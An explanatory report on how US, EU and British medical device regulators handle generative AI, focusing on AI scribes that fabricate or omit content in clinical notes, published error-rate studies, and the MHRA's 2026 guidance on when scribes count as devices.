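# How medical device regulators treat generative AI that can fabricate clinical content

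## Medical device law and generative models: the background

Medical device law governs the products, from bandages to pacemakers to software, that companies sell for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it in Great Britain. In the European Union, national authorities enforce the Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR). All three systems now have to deal with generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or sound. These models draft clinical notes, answer doctors' questions and talk to patients, and some of the fluent text they produce is false.

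*The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (Vainder, 2026) describes a patient's mother whose own physician used an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note. When she later needed a specialist, she asked for a copy of her records and found breast cancer listed in her medical history, though she had never had it. Her physician had not meant to add the diagnosis and didn't catch it before finalising the chart. Vainder, a paediatrician, heard the story second-hand and does not name the product.

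Probably no regulator had checked that software before it reached the consulting room. As of September 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative one, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. In England, where clinicians use 27 different scribes, MHRA had not classified them as medical devices by the end of August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The reasons lie partly in how the software works and partly in what brings a product under device law.

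### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit. To write, the program selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. For a note of n tokens drafted from a transcript, the probability of the whole is

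P(note | transcript) = P(t₁ | transcript) × P(t₂ | transcript, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | transcript, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

No term in that product measures whether the note is true. Because training rewards it, a good model usually gives high probability to what the transcript supports, but not always.

Suppose the model has just written "Past medical history:" and the patient said nothing on the subject. Notes in the training text usually have something after those words, and the model might assign probabilities of 90% to "none reported", 7% to "hypertension" and 3% to "breast cancer" (the figures are invented). If it chose in those proportions, one such note in ten would record an illness nobody mentioned. Developers can make the model choose the most likely token more often by lowering a setting called temperature, and the same transcript then produces much the same note each time. This helps only when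 the most likely continuation is right. If the patient's age and medication resemble those of many cancer patients in the training text, a wrong diagnosis of cancer may be the most likely continuation, and a low temperature will make the model write it consistently.

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, similarly explains that the output reflects predictions about relationships between words or pixels, and that training data with little relevance to the task can influence those predictions. FDA calls the resulting false content "hallucination." For clinical notes, a more exact term is "fabrication," meaning content that the source does not support. The rate of fabrication depends on the product and on how it is counted. Fabricated sentences are produced by the same process as accurate ones and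 read just as well.

### From the consultation to the record

AI scribes have spread fast. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to an online survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners in November 2025 used one regularly, up from 22% in August 2024. The prospect of less burnout helps explain their appeal. Gefen also cites an American study of 263 physicians and other health professionals in which reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though the study had no control group and relied heavily on self-reports.

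A microphone in the room records the conversation, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then condenses the transcript into a structured note, and often a letter as well. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. The text then goes into the patient's record and may later reach other doctors.

Errors can enter at the second step or the third. Stanciuc describes several that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name, apparently because of a mishearing. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. This is an omission, meaning that clinically relevant content in the source is missing from the output. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed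 nor discussed. In another case, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the record showed nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which step introduced an error. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, read in a urologist's letter to her family doctor that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Gefen writes that the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, and suspected the dictation or transcription, but could not determine how the claim had got in.

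The fourth step is supposed to catch all this. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells users of scribes, known in Britain as ambient voice technology (AVT), that they must check notes and letters before adding them to the record, and that they remain responsible for the record's accuracy. But a clinician in a hurry looks for signs that something is wrong, and a fluent note shows none. Vainder, who uses a scribe herself and likes it, finds short drafts safer because subtle errors are harder to spot in long ones. In the cases Healthwatch England heard about, patients had noticed errors that professionals had missed. Handwritten and typed notes contain mistakes too, however, and Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies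 than clinicians do on their own.

### What makes software a medical device

Whether device law covers a product depends on its intended purpose (in American usage, intended use), roughly what its maker sells it to do, rather than on the technology inside it. The US statute defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article meant for diagnosing a disease or other condition, for curing, easing, treating or preventing a disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. The EU and British definitions also start from what the manufacturer intends, list much the same medical purposes and mention software by name.

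FDA therefore regulates generative AI products only if they meet the definition of a medical device, a position set out in its 2024 briefing. The same foundation model, a large general model on which many companies can build, may be used in some products that are devices and others that are not. A tool built on it to train medical students is probably not a device, but one sold to analyse an individual patient's data and recommend a treatment is, and FDA concentrates its oversight on tools of this second kind.

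Congress has also excluded some software from the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act: software that provides administrative support to a health care facility, encourages a healthy lifestyle, serves as an electronic patient record, or stores or displays certain data, along with some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA also exercises enforcement discretion for products that may well be devices but pose so little risk that the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements.

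A maker largely controls which category its product falls into, because it writes the label and the advertising. But US law defines intended use as the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, and FDA can infer that intent from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as from the company's statements, so a website disclaimer does not by itself determine intended use.

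### Classes and routes to market

Once a product counts as a device, its risk class decides how much scrutiny it gets before sale. FDA assigns each device to Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). All three carry general controls such as registration, quality-system rules and the reporting of adverse events, and makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally sell without any prior review. For the others there are three main routes, which FDA set out again in FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025):

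- In a 510(k) notification, the maker of a low- to moderate-risk device shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, the predicate, in intended use, technological characteristics and, as needed, performance.
- A De Novo request is for a low- to moderate-risk device that is new enough to have no predicate.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

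Most AI devices so far have been cleared through FDA's 510(k) pathway, but that route may be harder for generative ones. FDA wrote in 2024 that when a generative device has the same intended use as an older, non-generative predicate, the agency would likely find that its technology differs in ways that raise new questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that raises such questions fails the 510(k) equivalence test, and its maker has to try De Novo or PMA instead.

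The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and has no central agency that approves them. For anything above Class I, the maker hires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to assess its quality system and technical documentation. The resulting certificate lets the maker put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. Makers of most Class I devices declare conformity themselves and apply the same mark; the only visible difference is that it lacks a notified body's four-digit number. Much software cannot take this easier route, because Rule 11 of the EU MDR puts software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa at least, in IIb if a resulting decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

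Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. *Determining if a technology is a medical device*, the MHRA's guide for developers, lists the classes as 1, 2a, 2b and 3, and leaves developers to decide whether their product is a device and which class it belongs to. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess the higher classes, while manufacturers of Class 1 devices can assess their own. The classification criteria still come from a 1993 EU directive, which the EU has since replaced and which has no equivalent of Rule 11. Software that needs a notified body's assessment in the EU may therefore be sold in Great Britain after only the manufacturer's own assessment.

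Class I status does not guarantee that anyone will catch a device's fabrications. Fortune (2025) reported on Annie, an Anima Health AI tool used in the NHS and placed in the same low-risk class as examination lights and bandages. Clinicians have to review the output of such tools before acting on it or entering it in a record. A false diagnosis still went into a patient's record, and the practice appeared not to have dealt with the tool's errors first.

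### Why generative output fits the system badly

Reviewers in all three systems want to know what a device is for and how well it does that. With older AI, they can usually find out. For example, a program that detects fractures takes an X-ray and returns a finding, so its maker can run it on a few thousand X-rays with known answers and count the mistakes.

Generative products accept open-ended input. A user can type anything, attach a laboratory report or describe a combination of symptoms that no developer foresaw, and FDA has noted that a slight change of phrasing can change the response. The maker cannot test every possible input, so it has to generalize from a sample. The output also varies, often by design, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the product will answer the same question correctly again. Because the output is free text, someone also has to judge whether it is right.

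One generative model can also summarise, translate, explain and diagnose, and unless the developer constrains it tightly, it may do some of these unasked. FDA gives the example of an app in which a patient enters a herb and a drug and reads what the literature reports about interactions between them. The agency normally applies enforcement discretion to this sort of product, but a generative version might go on to direct the patient to a different herb and drug, a function its maker never declared. Similarly, FDA says that software that summarises a visit may hallucinate a new diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, as happened to the woman with breast cancer in her chart. This is awkward for a system that sorts products by intended purpose, because a single fabricated sentence can briefly take a product outside that purpose.

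The last difficulty is that the device maker often does not own the model. Many companies build on a foundation model from another firm, which usually does not offer it as a medical device and may disclose little about its training data or design. FDA has long held that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. That responsibility is harder to meet when the supplier can alter the model while the product is in use. The Congressional Research Service points out that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, with further submissions when changes are needed. A supplier's update could change how a scribe or a chatbot behaves even if the device maker changed none of its own code. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative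 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, seeks comment on possible answers to these problems but changes no policy.

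## Fabricated content in clinical notes: definition and measured rates

Content in an AI scribe's note is fabricated if someone who heard the whole consultation could not point to a basis for it, even if it is true. For example, if a scribe writes "non-smoker" about a non-smoking patient who never mentioned smoking, the entry is correct only by chance, and the doctor has no more reason to trust it than a wrong one.

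### Fabrication and its neighbours

Suppose a woman telephones her doctor about a burning pain behind the breastbone, which has followed meals for six weeks. She takes ibuprofen daily for her knees, penicillin once gave her a rash, and her sister has diabetes. The doctor prescribes omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and asks her to book a blood test, but names no diagnosis. A scribe might produce any of these entries:

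| Entry in the note | Kind of content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrosternal burning after meals for six weeks | Paraphrase | "Retrosternal" is the medical word for behind the breastbone |
| Probable gastritis caused by ibuprofen | Inference | The doctor did not say so, but the symptoms and the drug suggest it |
| Abdomen soft and non-tender | Fabrication | Nobody can examine an abdomen by telephone |
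| History of diabetes | Wrong attribution | It is her sister who has diabetes |
| Started aripiprazole | Mishearing | The name of this antipsychotic sounds like omeprazole |
| Blood test done today | Plan recorded as done | She has yet to book it |
| No known drug allergies | Contradiction | She described a reaction to penicillin |
| (nothing about penicillin) | Omission | A later prescriber needs to know about the rash |

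The entries on diabetes, aripiprazole, the blood test and allergies are also fabrications in a broad sense, because the conversation does not support them. But each came from something said in the call, whereas nothing in the call led to the entry about a non-tender abdomen. An error's origin affects how a checker can find it. A search of the transcript for "diabetes" will find the word, which may reassure a hurried reader. If the speech recogniser wrote "aripiprazole", the transcript and the note will agree, and the checker will find the mistake only by listening to the recording. If the note omits something, it contains no text for the checker to compare with the transcript.

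Commercial products make all these errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes in *One note in three*. One product replaced Cetraben, a moisturising cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, and attributed a maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, two products recorded the splint as applied.

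Two of the three also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. The cause is probably the same as for an invented medical history, because most clinical notes have an examination section and most findings in it are normal. An invented normal finding can do more harm than a blank, because the next doctor will assume that someone examined the patient.

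Studies differ on which inferences count as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at the medical software company Augnito, sorts the claims in a note into direct statements, paraphrases, inferences, overreach and contradictions, and counts only overreach and contradictions as hallucination. Under this scheme, a scribe may write "likely peptic ulcer disease" when the conversation mentions burning stomach pain and antacids, but it may not add a drug, dose, test or procedure without a basis in the conversation. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, counts it as an error when the model supplies a cause that the text does not explicitly support. The entry about gastritis and ibuprofen would therefore be an error in the second study but not in the first.

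The Augnito researchers argue that penalising such inferences would push developers towards notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. Doctors do make such inferences in their own notes. But when an AI scribe makes one, the doctor may never have drawn that conclusion, and later readers will assume the doctor did. The stricter rule of penalising these inferences therefore seems better for a record of what happened in a consultation.

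### Words that nobody spoke

Fabrication can begin in the speech recogniser, before any text reaches the model that writes the note. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, is a generative model that writes a transcript token by token from the audio. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection centred on people with aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises their finding that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these fabrications, 38% (roughly 50 clips) were harmful, for example because they were violent or implied a false authority.

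*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Aphasia often slows speech, so 1% may be too high for an ordinary conversation. But consultations also have silences, such as when the doctor listens to a chest or types. The same paper cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of that text was filler, such as repeated acknowledgements and subtitle phrases. Developers have also trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so those may have the same fault.

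Sound quality is another suspected cause. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern about "lossy compression", in which a scribe, before transcribing, discards sound that its software treats as unimportant.

Speech recognition errors are easy to miss in an evaluation. If the recogniser adds a sentence that nobody said and the language model summarises it correctly, the note will still match the transcript.

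### Counting sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues tested the writing step alone, without speech recognition. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. They gave GPT-4 written transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations, and collected 450 notes in 18 rounds of 25, changing the prompt or the workflow between rounds. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

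The doctors found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of these (44%) major. In 82 sentences the content had no basis in the transcript, which is Asgari and colleagues' narrower definition of fabrication. Another 56 negated something clinically relevant, 33 mixed unrelated topics and 20 gave an unsupported cause. Major errors occurred in every section of the notes, most often in the plan, where colleagues and patients look for instructions.

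The omission rate was 3.45%, but it has a different denominator from the first rate. The doctors counted omissions against the transcripts, where 1,712 of 49,590 sentences held relevant content missing from the notes. Readers often compare the two rates without accounting for this. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for example, reports both as if they came from the roughly 13,000 sentences in the notes.

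Dividing both counts by the 450 notes gives a fair comparison of 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions per note. Omissions were thus nine times as common as fabrications, although the percentages suggest they were little more than twice as common. Only 16.7% of omissions were major, so the researchers stressed that fabrications are more likely to cause harm. That is true of individual errors, but the notes still contained 286 major omissions, compared with 84 major fabrications.

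The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 1.47% figure is dated. It also averages results from good and bad set-ups. In one round, the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and it produced 54 fabrications in 25 notes. In another round, with a reworded prompt, it produced one major fabrication. A scribe's error rate therefore depends on its maker's instructions as well as the underlying model.

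### From a sentence to a whole note

A doctor signs notes, not sentences. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a fabrication, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one fabricated sentence is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%, assuming fabrications occur independently. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which gives 35%.

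However, fabrications tend to occur in groups rather than independently, because a single problem can often cause several. The problem may be a noisy recording, a badly worded prompt, or a template with an examination section to fill when the consultation included no examination. More than a quarter of the fabrications that Asgari and colleagues found came from the single round with the list of facts. Grouping leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the errors in fewer notes. At this rate, a 20-sentence note contains 0.29 fabrications on average, and if they always occurred in threes, just under 10% of notes would contain any.

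Counting only major fabrications makes a larger difference, lowering the rate per sentence to 0.65% and the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one to 12%, again assuming independent errors. Even major fabrications vary widely in seriousness. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, a patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. A count of errors gives this entry the same weight as an invented remark about how well the patient slept.

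### Commercial scribes in tests and in clinics

The products that doctors buy add their own speech recognition, templates and prompts to a model. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these products with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and researchers played the patients. The residents then checked 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, spread over 70% of the notes. Most of the errors (88) were omissions. Only ten were additions, and another ten were wrong output, such as linking the contrast agent to the wrong test. The rest were irrelevant or misplaced text.

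The best evidence from real patients comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the graded drafts and omissions in 18%. They also rated, from 0 to 5, the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, and 5.3% of the graded drafts contained an error rated 4 or 5.

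The examples are as close as the research comes to documented patient cases. One draft wrongly said that a patient had diabetes, another that a patient was taking methadone, and a third included a mistaken instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. A spouse's anxiety drug appeared as the patient's own. The physicians caught these errors in the drafts, but the errors described earlier, about breast cancer and psychedelic mushrooms, had entered the patients' records.

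The survey counted misattributed information separately, as "accidental inclusion", which appeared in 9.3% of drafts. A relative's illness recorded as the patient's would therefore not raise the hallucination figure. Under the broad definition of fabrication, the share of drafts affected could be as high as 21%, although accidental inclusion also covers irrelevant material. The study probably also undercounts errors, because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot and graded their own visits from memory. Any fabrication they overlooked counted as accurate text. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found errors to be infrequent but has the same weakness, since clinicians audited their own notes.

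Official tests have produced worse results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's purchasing agency had chosen 20 scribes for health-care providers to buy. Each supplier received the same two simulated recordings and sent back notes, which medical professionals checked. Nine of the 20 products fabricated content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Note accuracy made up 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

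The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that testing had revealed these errors and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, so the tests do predate the current models, though perhaps not by as much as Falk suggests. The tests may also have made the products look better than they are, because suppliers generated the notes on their own premises. The auditor pointed out that suppliers could have run each recording several times or edited the results, although they signed a statement that they had not edited them.

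Newer products still fabricate content. Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes in June and August 2026 and had Claude Opus 5, a language model, search each one 12 times for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute every candidate that looked important, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived. At least one of these errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%), and the rate for individual products ranged from 21% to 42%. The researchers warn against ranking the products, partly because one received written transcripts and the other two received audio.

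Only some of these failures are fabrications. Additions made up 29% of the verified findings, wrong output 33% and omissions 23%. Some failures might not occur in a hospital where the scribe can access the patient's record. Without a record, the products invented names and sexes for patients; one patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The share of affected notes fell to 24.8% when invented identities and dates were excluded.

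The census also confirms that errors cluster in certain notes. The 12 searches overlapped, so the 618 findings represent between 265 and 529 distinct errors. If that many errors were spread at random over the 565 notes, between 37% and 61% of notes would have had at least one, but only 31% did. The median note had no verified finding and the worst had 18.

These studies do not establish a trend. The oldest graded a 2023 model sentence by sentence, and the newest graded 2026 products note by note under different rules, so some of any apparent rise or fall between them comes from the difference in method.

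### Why published rates disagree

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies did not all measure the same thing, so a wide range is unsurprising.

The sources report rates in different units. Asgari and colleagues count per sentence, Taylor and colleagues per note, and the Auditor General of Ontario per product. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which tested a scribe that uses video as well as audio, counts per data point. In simulated medication histories, 46 of 2,160 data points (about 2%) were wrong, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies. Rates can sometimes be converted from one unit to another. If each Ontario product's two notes were independent, nine failures among 20 products would mean a fabrication in about 26% of notes. A rate of 1.47% per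 sentence gives the same figure for a 20-sentence note, but this is weak evidence that the rates agree, because every Ontario product was tested on the same two recordings.

Comparing studies by each error type's share of all errors is even more likely to mislead. Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one of the products that Biro and colleagues tested and 54% from the other, against 23% in the 2026 census. But the census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that the Californian physicians reported, so its lower share doesn't show that scribes now omit less. The share is low mainly because the census's strict reviewing models rejected most of the candidate omissions. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that automated graders do little better than chance at noticing missing content.

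The grader's strictness may affect measured rates more than anything else. Fox and colleagues reviewed the same candidate errors in 115 of their notes twice, using the same evidence. The reviewing models flagged 27.8% of the notes under the original instruction, which was to refute a candidate error if refuting it was at all defensible. One of those models flagged 96.5% when told to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

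Two clinicians checked samples of the census without knowing which candidate errors the models had accepted. They judged 32 of 33 accepted candidates to be genuine errors, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. Either the figure of 31.3% is well below what a doctor would find, or clinicians usually confirm an error when asked to.

The Augnito researchers found a similar swing when they changed what counted as support for a claim. A grading model that accepted only explicit statements in the transcript marked 35.2% of claims, on average, as hallucinated in notes from 100 consultations. When the grader could also accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. *Beyond Literal Summarization* presents the lower figure as more accurate. But the second grader could also consult medical reference sources and look for evidence in every section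 of the facts drawn from the transcript, so inference does not account for the whole drop. The similar averages also don't show that the grader and the annotators flagged the same claims.

Human graders are an inconsistent standard. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fox and colleagues also cite an older study of PDQI-9, a common scale for note quality, in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

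This unreliability makes comparisons between AI scribes and people less certain. In a Veterans Health Administration study of five simulated visits, raters who did not know who had written each note preferred those by human clinicians to those by 11 scribes in every case, UW Medicine reported. The scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or speakers wore masks, according to The Hospitalist. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from a real outpatient service and reported a different result. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, mostly for thoroughness and organisation, but slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. Clinicians may take more care over a note written for a study than over one written at the end of a clinic. Simulated visits also tend to be shorter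 and tidier than real ones, which should favour the scribes, but they let researchers know exactly what was said.

The choice of reference also affects the rates measured in human notes. Clinicians legitimately record things that nobody said aloud, such as a limp, a measurement or a result from the chart, and a grader who has only the transcript will find no support for them. In a comparison by a scribe vendor's staff (Palm et al., 2025, as summarised by Fox et al.), graders reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some physicians may have invented things, but much of the 20% probably consists of what they saw or already knew, so the 11-point difference is more informative than the 31%.

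A hospital that wants to measure its own fabrication rate needs recordings, or at least transcripts, to check the notes against. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, found few independent studies of accuracy and warned that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts.

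## When an AI scribe counts as a medical device

Device law covers products that their makers intend for diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients. The argument for selling an AI scribe as ordinary software is that its maker intends it for documenting consultations, so it is not a medical device. In July 2026 the MHRA accepted this reasoning for scribes that only document. Sweden's regulator had already reached a different conclusion about at least one product.

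### Where the argument can fail

The statement about device law is accurate, but whether a scribe qualifies depends on what counts as the manufacturer's intention. Under the EU MDR, a product's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The British definition is similar. Andrea Blatti, a doctoral student at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, points out in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (2025) that how people actually use the software does not count under these rules. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a dispute over a system that recorded brain activity, the EU's Court of Justice held that use in a medical context was not enough and that the purpose defined by the manufacturer had to be specifically medical. So a scribe does not become a medical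 device just because doctors diagnose patients from its summaries.

The statement about scribes is false for many products on the market. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device, according to Yesil Science's *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (2026). None of the suppliers had registered its product as a device, and they relied on disclaimers instead. Scribes also acquire functions after launch. Tandem Health, a Swedish scribe company, announced in June 2026 that it had added clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient.

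Even for a product that only documents, the argument also assumes, without saying so, that documenting a consultation is not part of diagnosing or treating the patient. This assumption is where the regulators disagree. Doctors reason from notes, so a scribe influences their decisions, but so does a paper notebook, which nobody regulates as a device. A thermometer is a device, even though it doesn't make a diagnosis, because it supplies a measurement that the doctor did not have. A notebook holds only what the doctor puts into it. A scribe falls between the two because its raw material comes from the people in the room, but the model selects and words what goes into the note.

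### How Britain changed its position

The uncertainty in Britain began in February 2025, when the MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products, as the law firm Bristows recounts in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. NHS England followed in April with guidance on scribes. As Blatti summarises it, software that only turned speech into text was not a device, but software that used generative AI to summarise the transcript was. Practically every product sold as an AI scribe produces such summaries. Austin (2025), a consultant on device regulation, described NHS England as treating the technology as a medical device in its own right and no longer as just a productivity aid.

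NHS England influences what hospitals buy, though it does not enforce device law. On 29 October 2025 it invited suppliers to apply for a national registry of scribes and required them to hold Class I device status, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page. It published the registry on 16 January 2026. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and most makers of Class I devices assess their own products, so neither step required an outside body to check what the software wrote. A listing was not a ruling by the regulator either. MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, calls the registry a procurement aid.

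Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, scribes intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes are not medical devices, so long as a clinician reviews the output. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical action on their own, are devices.

The same day, the MHRA's chief executive and NHS England's technology director wrote jointly to hospitals. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), tells boards to find out what their scribe can do, make sure it has device certification if it needs it, and have a process for reviewing any new function that could change the product's status. The registry stayed open. NHS England removed its account of device law from its guidance, Bristows reports, and the MHRA revised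 the mental health guidance to match.

Under the new guidance, a scribe that had needed Class I status to get onto the registry could now count as ordinary software, provided its maker made no claims for it beyond scribing. No statute or product changed that day. The guidance covers only England, Scotland and Wales, because Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR.

### The MHRA's nine examples

Most of the guidance's substance is in its nine examples of hypothetical products. The MHRA does not assign these products classes, so the last column below shows classes inferred from the rules it cites.

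| Product | Device? | What decides it | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a consultation | No | It records what people said | None |
| Summary of a consultation | No | It adds nothing beyond what they discussed | None |
| Structured entries for problem lists, medication lists or order sets | No | It reorganises information for the clinician to confirm | None |
| Suggested clinical codes | No | It matches codes to terms that someone spoke | None |
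| Draft letter or discharge summary, including data from the patient's record | No | It presents existing information | None |
| Summary with optional "generated insights" | Yes | The insights suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | IIa if they include diagnoses |
| Plain summary that the maker says "guides diagnosis" | Yes | The maker claims a medical purpose | IIa |
| Agent that files its own notes and orders tests | Yes | It makes and carries out clinical decisions | IIa if its analysis is decisive for diagnosis, otherwise I |
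| Report with suggested diagnoses based on test results | Yes | Clinicians are meant to rely on the suggestions | IIa |

The classes follow from two rules in the 1993 directive that British law still uses. Rule 10 puts a device in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and Rule 12 puts active devices, including software, in Class I if no other rule covers them. The MHRA reads "direct diagnosis" broadly. Software meets the test if it provides the diagnosis by itself, gives decisive information for one, or is claimed by its maker to be able to support a clinician in performing diagnostic tasks. In the MHRA's example, a scribe estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, and clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Such a product is in Class IIa and needs certification by an approved body.

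The example about codes shows the boundary most precisely. A scribe may suggest the code for asthma if someone in the room said "asthma", but it may not deduce a diagnosis that nobody stated. A scribe that proposed a code for gastritis after the telephone call about heartburn described earlier would have deduced the diagnosis. The Augnito researchers favour reasonable inferences of this kind, but in Britain a product designed to add unspoken diagnoses would probably be a medical device.

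An AI scribe that fills in order sets and medication lists, and even reminds the clinician about data that may be missing, stays outside device law as long as its maker does not intend it to produce new information that would affect a clinical decision. A reminder that the allergy field is empty seems to meet that condition. A reminder to ask a patient with chest pain whether the pain spreads to the arm is harder to call administrative, because a person or model has to select the questions relevant to that patient.

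In the example with "generated insights", the imaginary maker labels its product as administrative, denies that it offers clinical suggestions, and warns users on screen that the insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. But users can ask for a summary with insights, and the maker promotes the feature in its sales material. The MHRA concludes that the product is a device. Elsewhere in the guidance, it rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" where the maker claims or implies the opposite in its marketing. The Australian suppliers' disclaimers would therefore probably fail in Britain if their products had similar functions.

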